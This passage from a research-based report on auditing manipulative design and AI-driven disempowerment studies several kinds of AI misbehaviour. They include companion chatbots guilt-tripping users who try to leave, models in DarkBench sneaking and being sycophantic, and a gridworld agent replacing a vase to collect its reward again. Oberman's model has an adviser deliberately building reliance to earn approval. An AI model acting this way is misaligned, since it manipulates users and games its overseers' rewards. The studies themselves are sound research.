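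The rise from 11 percent to 76 percent is not evidence that dark patterns became more common, because the later study looked at a different kind of business and used people instead of a text-collecting program. To measure a trend, auditors would have to repeat the same tasks on the same services with the same coding rules.

A count of dark patterns also gives the same weight to designs with very different effects. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an experiment on cookie notices by Nouwens and colleagues (2020). Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, but whether the notice blocked the page or appeared as a banner did not affect consent.

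### Does steering annoy people?

If steering made people unhappy, companies could detect it with a satisfaction survey and wouldn't need an audit. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested whether it does. They asked a large sample of Americans to fill in what looked like a survey about privacy. Near the end, they offered participants identity-theft protection, free at first and then for a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

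The control group could accept or decline. The version with mild dark patterns had an accept button marked as recommended and a second button labelled "Other options". People who clicked the second button had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added several screens about the dangers of identity theft, which people could not skip straight away, and a confusingly worded question.

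| Version | Accepted, among those who finished | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The figures come from slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator. Based on the second column, the steering effect was 14 percentage points for the mild version and 26 for the aggressive one. If everyone who would accept a neutral offer would also accept a steered one, more than half of those who accepted the mild version did so because of its design.

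At the end, participants rated their mood on a seven-point scale and reported how free they had felt to refuse. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a strong backlash against the aggressive version but not against the mild one. Dropouts fit this pattern. Counting them lowers the acceptance rate by five percentage points for the aggressive version, which implies that more than a tenth of that group quit, but by only one point for the mild version.

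Heavy steering could therefore be detected from people's dissatisfaction, but mild steering could not, even though it more than doubled acceptance. A company that tested both designs and tracked satisfaction scores would have good reason to choose the mild one. If the service had been real, some people might have become annoyed when the first bill arrived. A survey then might have detected the problem, but only after people had paid.

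In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked best, while urging people to act immediately had no clear effect. When a design used dark patterns, the price of the service hardly affected how many people bought it. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats purchases as evidence of preferences, since people usually buy less of something when it costs more.

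Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version, although other studies have found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns. Sceptics of regulation argue that motivated consumers can protect themselves. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, examines this claim. Auditors can test it for a particular service by telling volunteers in advance what to refuse. If many still end up accepting, lack of motivation is not the explanation.

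### Testing chatbots for dark patterns

A chatbot can steer people without buttons. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six kinds of behaviour, using 660 prompts written with help from language models. Three of those 14 models then judged each of the 9,240 replies.

| Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase it | 79% |
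| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Writing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Giving the impression of being a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to support a user's beliefs | 13% |

The average was 48 percent. Individual models ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are all old now, so the scores mainly illustrate the method.

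Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so the 48 percent is also not the rate in ordinary conversations. In one of the retention prompts, a user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend". A warm reply may count as a dark pattern, though many people would think worse of a cold one. Harmful generation is a different kind of problem, because a model that writes a misleading essay on request is doing what the user asked.

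Brand bias best fits the idea of steering. An auditor can check for it by asking models from different developers which chatbot is best and comparing their answers. Models in the GPT-4 family favoured their own developer in about half to two-thirds of replies, while Mistral 7B favoured its own in only 1 percent.

Later tests examine relationships more closely. *INTIMA* (2025) used 368 prompts based partly on what people post about their AI companions, and sorted replies by whether they encouraged companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither. All the models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Neither benchmark measures how the replies affect people, which requires an experiment.

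### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when someone tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent included a farewell, and longer conversations included one more often.

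The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified the replies. Manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints of something the user would miss, and role-played attempts to hold the user back.

The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app can operate without them.

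De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies worked by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion they had built. Participants then sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could leave at any point or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

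| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

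The most effective reply kept people talking six times as long as a polite farewell did, but did not make them more likely to say they would leave the app or criticise it. As with the mild dark patterns, measuring dissatisfaction identified the crude tactics but not the one that worked best. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, this reply made participants more curious than a polite farewell did, but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing.

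When De Freitas and colleagues asked directly about manipulation, however, people rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. A company that asks users only whether they enjoyed the chat or plan to stay will miss manipulation that it could detect by asking whether the app tried to stop them leaving.

The extent of the harm is uncertain. The extra time was under a minute and a half, and everyone could still leave. But among a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to go, and 43 percent answered out of politeness. Everyone in that sample was acting against a wish they had just expressed. The experiments covered one conversation each, so they provide no evidence about someone who gets such replies every night for a year, or about whether users who say they would quit actually do.

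### Assistants that choose what people buy

When an AI agent does the shopping, the website can steer the purchase by influencing the agent, and the agent can steer it by influencing its user.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and sent AI agents to buy things, while randomly changing each product's position, price, rating and labels. All the models favoured products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. The models avoided products marked as sponsored and preferred those the shop endorsed. When another AI made small changes to a product's description to suit these buyers, the product's share of sales could rise substantially.

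Agents can also fall for dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested web agents on 700 tasks with pages containing dark patterns, 100 of them on real websites. The patterns steered agents to the designer's intended outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Models have improved a great deal since, so the exact rates are out of date, but the result is a reason to audit an agent's purchases even if the user never sees a manipulative page.

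*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. The study assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. People had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements higher. Once they learned about the advertising, they described it as manipulative and intrusive, so their first ratings were a poor measure of what they thought of the practice.

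An auditor can measure this kind of steering by randomising which options the assistant has an incentive to promote. Suppose Leila's agent recommends a certain flat to 12 percent of test tenants when the landlord pays no commission, and to 30 percent of otherwise identical tenants when the landlord pays one. The steering effect is 18 percentage points, even if every recommendation sounds reasonable. Only the company can run this test properly, because outsiders usually can't change who pays commission.

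### The law in late 2026

The FTC's case against Amazon ended in September 2025 with a $2.5 billion settlement, including $1.5 billion for refunds. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and to let them cancel by the same method they used to join. These terms cover two things an audit records, the wording of options and the effort needed to choose them.

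The FTC also adopted a general "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have required all companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, as Crowell's *Clicking All the Right Boxes* (2026) recounts. The agency started again in March 2026 by asking whether a new rule was needed, without proposing a draft, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) notes that the FTC still enforces an existing law on online subscriptions. Some local rules go further. New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start since 1 October 2026, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*.

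The European Union's Digital Services Act bans manipulative design, but only on online platforms. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would extend the ban to every business with an online interface. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could add to a blacklist of designs that are always illegal, and in large cross-border cases it could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

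Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes a blacklist of ten practices, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and repeated pop-ups. Every online subscription would need a cancellation button, and a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively agreed.

The proposal also covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. For these, it mostly requires an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves the work to users and fears another set of confusing controls like cookie banners. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting businesses and users' experience. Among people who answered its consultation and supported action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted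 users to be able to opt in. An audit that checked only for an off switch would give the same score whether a feature was on or off by default, so it also has to record the default.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. The law could therefore cover an AI companion's plea for a user to stay, even when the user buys nothing. The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September, would bar companions and general chatbots that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. A one-off audit can't test for a harm that may take months to appear, and *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) asks how a provider could do so.

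### Where audits go wrong

Auditors often disagree about what counts as a dark pattern. Kran and colleagues compared their AI judges with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The three AI judges scored between 0.90 and 0.98 for harmful content but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking, and one judge scored 0.27 for sycophancy. That judge had agreed with the humans on 89 percent of replies. Because sycophancy was rare, two judges who mostly answered "no" would have agreed about 85 percent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.89 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.27. Reporting only the percentage of agreement can hide agreement this weak. Counts of clicks and seconds are much easier to agree on, though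 they cover less of what matters.

Auditors also have to sample chatbot conversations, because replies vary with the user's wording, the earlier conversation and anything the system has stored. The six clicks to cancel a subscription, by contrast, are the same for every auditor. With 200 replies, De Freitas and colleagues' figure of 26.5 percent for Character.ai has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is precise enough for a common tactic. But if an app used a tactic in one conversation out of 1,000, a sample of 200 would miss it 82 percent of the time. An auditor would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

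The sample also has to resemble real use. The companion-app audit used new accounts or fresh conversations and only four exchanges, while someone who has used an app for two years may get very different replies. DarkBench tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their products. Bringing back the comparison of opposites would improve chat audits. A tester could tell an assistant in some conversations that they want to upgrade their plan and in others that they want to cancel it, then count how often it objects in each case.

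A harder problem is that some steering helps people. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that participation in a large US company's pension plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the company began enrolling new employees automatically. Employees could opt out, and most people would call this default a benefit. But many employees also stayed at the low default contribution, including some who might have saved more if they had chosen for themselves. The formula for a steering effect gives the pension default a higher value than the aggressive dark patterns.

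Researchers therefore can't tell help from manipulation by the size of the effect. A better test is to tell people how the design influenced them and let them choose again, with both options equally easy. If most employees stay in the pension plan and most buyers cancel the identity-theft protection, the pension design probably served people better. The test works less well if people's preferences have adapted, and it requires a choice they can still reverse. That is easy for a pension contribution made last month and much harder for a house sold on an agent's advice.

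## Whether lost options can be recovered

Tomas let his accounting assistant overwrite his original records, and practice cannot bring them back. He has also forgotten how to do bookkeeping, but he could relearn it from a course. He could hire a bookkeeper instead only if some are still in business.

Reversibility is how fully someone can restore the options they had before, and how much time, money and effort that takes. An auditor has to check it separately for the state of the world, for people's skills and for the institutions that would have to take a task back, because any one of these can survive when the others are lost. A complete backup of Tomas's records is little use to him if neither he nor anyone he can hire knows how to read it.

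### How much has become unreachable

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out to stop AI agents from doing needless damage while they carry out a task. Their measure compares the current state of the world with a baseline state. It averages how much less reachable each of the n possible states has become:

relative reachability = (1/n) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

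Here R(x, s) is the probability of getting from state x to state s by the best available route. An analyst can multiply R by a discount factor for each step of the route, so that slow repairs count as partial losses. If Tomas could rebuild a lost ledger from bank statements in 30 hours, and the discount factor is 0.99 per hour, the reachability of having the ledger falls from 1 to 0.99³⁰ = 0.74.

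Krakovna and colleagues calculate which states the AI agent could still reach, but to measure disempowerment, an analyst would have to calculate which ones the person could still reach through their own actions alone.

Suppose Tomas has two sets of old records, one on his laptop and one on a website that is about to close. Each set is either intact or gone, which gives four states. He can delete a set but never restore one, so with both sets intact he can reach all four. The website then closes and the assistant overwrites the records on his laptop, leaving only the state in which both sets are gone.

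| Baseline | States he could reach from it | Score after the assistant overwrites the laptop records | Score if the assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 4 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 | (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 |
| The same day, had the assistant done nothing | 2 | (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25 | 0 |

An auditor who uses the starting-state baseline holds the assistant responsible for the website's closure. With the second baseline, the score reflects only what the assistant did, but the standard is low. If any competent assistant would have copied the website's records in time, the auditor could use the result of doing so as the baseline instead, and the score would be 0.75 again.

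Krakovna and colleagues found that a poor baseline can also make an AI behave badly. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for changes from the starting state took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. In another, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under some versions of the penalty that compared outcomes with doing nothing from the start, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

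That baseline also has a weakness. If an AI is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so almost anything else it does looks harmless by comparison. The same could happen with an office that has come to depend on AI. If an auditor compares each update with switching the AI off, no update will seem to take anything away.

Relative reachability has an advantage over channel-capacity empowerment because gains don't offset losses in its score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent destroys one reachable state and creates another, empowerment may not change, while relative reachability records the loss. But it also records a loss when someone breaks eggs to make an omelette. Anyone using it to track disempowerment should therefore report people's gains alongside the score, and probably give more weight to states that people care about, as Krakovna and colleagues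 suggest.

### What it is worth to wait

Tomas doesn't yet know whether he will want his old ledger again. In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to value keeping an option open in this situation. They considered decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley, where the development can't be undone and people may later learn what the valley was worth.

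Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a two-period example whose numbers also fit a firm deciding whether to close its accounts department and use AI instead. Suppose closing the department costs $1 million and the firm could never rebuild it. The AI is equally likely to turn out to be worth $4 million or nothing.

Closing now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = $1 million on average. Keeping the department for good is worth 0, so if these are the only choices, the firm should close it. But if the firm will learn in a year whether the AI works, it can wait and close the department only if it does, which gives it a 50 percent chance of gaining $3 million. If a year's delay reduces the value of that gain by 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = $1.35 million.

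The firm would get $0.9 million of this just by closing the department a year later, whatever it learned. The other $0.45 million is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is not worthwhile if the delay costs more than a third of the value.

The example assumes that the firm will learn how good the AI is even if it waits. If the firm can learn this only by using the AI, it learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth $0.9 million, less than acting now. The firm could instead try the AI for a year while keeping the department. Even if the AI produced nothing of value during the trial, this would be better than closing the department immediately, as long as running both cost less than $0.35 million.

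Delay can also do irreversible harm. A hospital that waits a year to adopt a better cancer test will miss some cancers, and those patients can't wait while the hospital learns more about the test. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to keep decisions reversible where that is easy than to postpone useful AI. Option value is also hard to calculate for a whole society, because nobody has reliable probabilities for how AI will turn out.

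### Taking the AI away

For skills, researchers can observe part of the answer by removing the AI. In a withdrawal test, they measure what people can do before they adopt an AI system, let them use it for a while, take it away and measure again:

change in skill = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance before adopting it

But people also change for other reasons. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their unaided performance improved substantially from the first stage to the last, so this formula would have shown a gain. But in the last stage, those who had asked the AI for help correctly solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The AI may have slowed their learning, or people who found the puzzles harder may have been more likely to ask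 for help.

Random assignment separates these explanations. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. The gap may have been exaggerated because the researchers excluded weak participants using a test on which the AI group could get help. In a second experiment, with 585 people and a fairer way of excluding participants, the AI group solved 71 percent and the group working alone solved 77 percent.

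The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. These groups had performed similarly at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them.

The adults who asked for answers had missed some practice and may have lost the habit of trying, since skipping a problem carried no penalty, but they would not have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes. *AI as Teammate* (2026) reserves the term "deskilling" for the loss of a skill that someone has used for years, and argues that bringing back the missing practice should, in principle, reverse it. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to keep testing people after the AI is withdrawn and record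 how long they take to return to their old level, because a single test cannot show whether someone needs two afternoons or two years to recover.

### Finding polyps without AI

The best-known evidence on established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

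*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, their detection rate was 28.4 percent in the three months before the system arrived (226 of 795 patients) and 22.4 percent in the three months after (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

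The study was not randomised, and much else changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking for polyps. If they hurried through a longer list, they might have found fewer polyps with or without AI.

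The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months will probably have a more ordinary three months next. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were rare. The result is worth investigating further, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI made the doctors worse.

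Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
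|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest a possible reason the Polish result differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so they may have become less attentive in a way that wears off once the AI is gone.

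The Norwegian study is also inconclusive. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI had not helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning. On average, they had been in the study about 17 months longer by the last phase than in the first, and their improvement over that time could have masked a loss.

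AI may also help some doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, though it covered only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would use AI first while others worked without it, and the groups would then swap.

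### People who supervise AI agents

A doctor using a polyp detector still performs the whole examination, but someone supervising an AI agent may only read and approve its plan. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this kind of supervision erodes the skills it requires. Supervisors have to know how to do a task to notice an agent's mistakes, but supervising gives them few chances to do it. They call this an "irony of automation", a term the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge introduced in 1983.

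They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Tired or out-of-practice supervisors approve more without checking. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, agents will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, and supervisors will check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues infer this from research on automation and chatbots. They report no new experiment, and no study they describe measured the same supervisors before and after a year of overseeing agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers evidence of a related problem. It studied 36 people overseeing agents and found that their confidence was about the same on every task, although how well they detected defects varied a great deal. If supervisors' skills did decline, their confidence would probably not reveal it.

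As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. This would maintain their skills and, if the employer records the results, could also serve as a repeated withdrawal test. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, as in Krueger's test for careless approval, though they warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff.

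Regular practice would also help keep an organisation from losing everyone who understands the work. Recovery can get much harder near that point. Suppose a tax office needs 20 people who can check returns by hand, and each person who knows how can train two others a year. If six remain, the office will have 18 after one year and 54 after two. If only two remain, it will take three years to pass 20. If none remain, the office has to find teachers elsewhere, and other offices may have let the skill lapse too. An auditor should therefore measure how many people can still do a task and how fast they could train others, in addition to the average employee's performance.

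### Happier with no way back

People usually say they want to be able to change their minds. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) tested whether having that option makes them more satisfied with what they choose.

In one experiment, students learned to print photographs and each kept one of their two prints. Some had several days to swap it for the other, while the rest had to make a final choice. Only one student swapped. Over the next few days, students who could not swap came to prefer their print more strongly than those who could. The difference remained about a week later, after the deadline for swapping had passed. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

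The students with a final choice might simply have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment. People ranked nine art posters, chose between their third and fourth favourites, and then learned whether they could exchange the one they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, they ranked all nine again. The chosen poster rose by an average of 0.71 places among the 14 people who could not exchange it and hardly moved among the 15 who could. When the researchers described the two arrangements to another 89 people, 66.3 percent said they would prefer the one that allowed exchanges.

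Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people keep looking for faults in an outcome while they can change it, but look for the good in it when they cannot. If this also happens with software, a company that removed an "undo" button might see its satisfaction ratings rise, which would mislead anyone using those ratings to detect lost options.

These small experiments with photographs and posters are weak evidence about how people would feel after losing a profession or their financial records. SwitchTube's users were most satisfied with the version that let them change modes at any time. They had a new choice every time they opened the app, whereas the students had a single object to get used to.

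The results support the first premise of the adaptive preference argument, that what people want adjusts to what they can get. Gilbert and Ebert don't conclude from this that final choices are better for people, though someone who equates welfare with satisfaction might. They accept that being able to change one's mind is valuable when a mistake could be dreadful and people know little about the options in advance. Many decisions about handing work to AI meet both conditions.

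### Skills that nobody needs

Losing a skill is not always a problem, as with the sailor who relies on GPS. People can also use the hours they would have spent practising for something else. If Tomas can get accurate accounts from his assistant, a rival assistant or a human bookkeeper, he has lost very little by forgetting how to do them himself.

A rough calculation can support this reply. Suppose Tomas would need 10 hours of practice a year to keep up his bookkeeping skills, and each year his assistant has a 5 percent chance of failing and leaving him with 60 hours of work that those skills would have saved. Practising would save him an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 hours a year, so it isn't worth the 10 hours it takes.

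But this assumes that only his assistant fails. If it fails for all its users in the same week and few bookkeepers are left to hire, sorting out the mess might take him 400 hours, and practising would save an average of 20 hours. A loss that is harmless for each person can therefore be serious when everyone shares it. Society can avoid this without every customer keeping up the skill, as long as enough bookkeepers do.

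The reply also holds only if the AI is at least as good as the people it replaces. In the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, and the same confounders apply. But if a better study showed this pattern, a hospital could not say that the AI had made up for the lost skill.

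Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. This is a good reason to treat the skills needed for checking AI differently from other skills. An accountant probably loses nothing important by no longer adding up columns by hand, but an accountant who can't tell when a total is wrong can't detect the AI's failures.

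## Options that remain but are no longer used

Someone who takes an AI system's advice is always free to ignore it, so a count of their options stays the same even if they never overrule it. An accountant, for example, may still be able to spot a wrong total but have stopped looking. To detect this kind of loss, researchers need to measure behaviour, most directly through reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice.

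### How reliance reduces power

Oberman models reliance as a quantity that changes with use. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering messages have a high η. Growth slows as ε approaches 1, because the person has less independent behaviour left to lose.

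The person's power is the value they can still guarantee by their own choices, even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. Oberman assumes the worst case, following the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Relying on a kind adviser therefore reduces a person's power as much as relying on a hostile one.

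In the paper's smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0. Left alone, they always choose the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy alternative, they choose the hard task in only 1 − ε of the rounds, so their guaranteed value is 1 − ε per round.

### Why an adviser would build reliance

Suppose the adviser's reward is the user's approval. A straight answer earns 1 + ε, where ε is the user's reliance on the adviser, because more reliant users second-guess the same answer less and rate it higher. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and earns 0.9 + ε, but it raises reliance by 0.01 × (1 − ε). Approval in each round is worth 95 percent as much to the adviser as approval in the round before, and reliance does not fade.

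Building reliance therefore costs 0.1 now and brings in 0.01 × (1 − ε) in every later round. After discounting, the later rounds are worth 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 19 times as much as one round today, so the message pays for itself if

19 × 0.01 × (1 − ε) > 0.1

The left side starts at 0.19, so the condition holds at first. The two sides are equal when ε is 0.474. After k such messages, ε is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which first exceeds 0.474 at the 64th message. The adviser's best strategy is to send all 64 at the start and give straight answers after that.

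| | 1st message | 33rd message | After the 64th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Guaranteed value per round | 1 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Approval per round | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.47 |

An adviser that gave only straight answers would earn approval of 1 per round. Approval ends up almost 50% higher than that, while the value the person can guarantee falls by almost half.

The result depends on how patient the adviser is and how quickly people return to their own judgement. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.95, all later rounds together would be worth only 9 times as much as the current one, and the adviser would never gain overall from building reliance. It also would not gain overall if reliance faded by 5 percent a round.

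Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance. The high ratings for some potentially disempowering Claude conversations are consistent with this, but nobody measured those users' reliance. In Oberman's model, reliance also grows no matter how bad the advice is. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another route.

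Growth may also be slower than in the model. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people assigned to social and emotional AI use for five weeks reported more attachment and satisfaction, but no measurable increase in dependency. This is some evidence against rapid growth, though people may not notice themselves becoming dependent.

### The steered world and the lost guarantee

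Oberman divides a person's total loss into two parts and subtracts a credit for help:

loss = value lost because the world has changed + guarantee lost through reliance − credit for a helpful adviser

Suppose Tomas could have secured 10 units of value on his own when he adopted his accounting assistant. On its advice, he cancelled a cheap bookkeeping contract that he cannot get back, so the most he could now secure on his own is 8. He also follows most of the assistant's recommendations, so he could guarantee only 5 if its advice turned bad. The advice is actually decent, and he gets 7. His loss is (10 − 8) + (8 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 3.

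If the advice were good enough to get him 12, the credit would be 7 and the loss −2, an overall gain. Heavy use of AI therefore does not by itself produce a loss in the formula. But a total of zero can hide a large loss of control, so an auditor should report each part separately. In the small example, an adviser that always recommends the hard task leaves the person with the full value of 1 per round, yet the person could not resist if its recommendations changed.

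Calculating these values for a real user would require the same kind of world model as calculating individual power. The formula also always compares the person with how they were at the start, and does not separately account for skills they forget. Reliance itself is easier to estimate than these values.

### How often people overrule advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can measure both if they know which advice is wrong, for example because they planted the errors.

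In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds could ask a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles incorrectly. People who asked followed its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 percent of the time.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were tempting ones that many people give without help. Accuracy is better evidence of that influence. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

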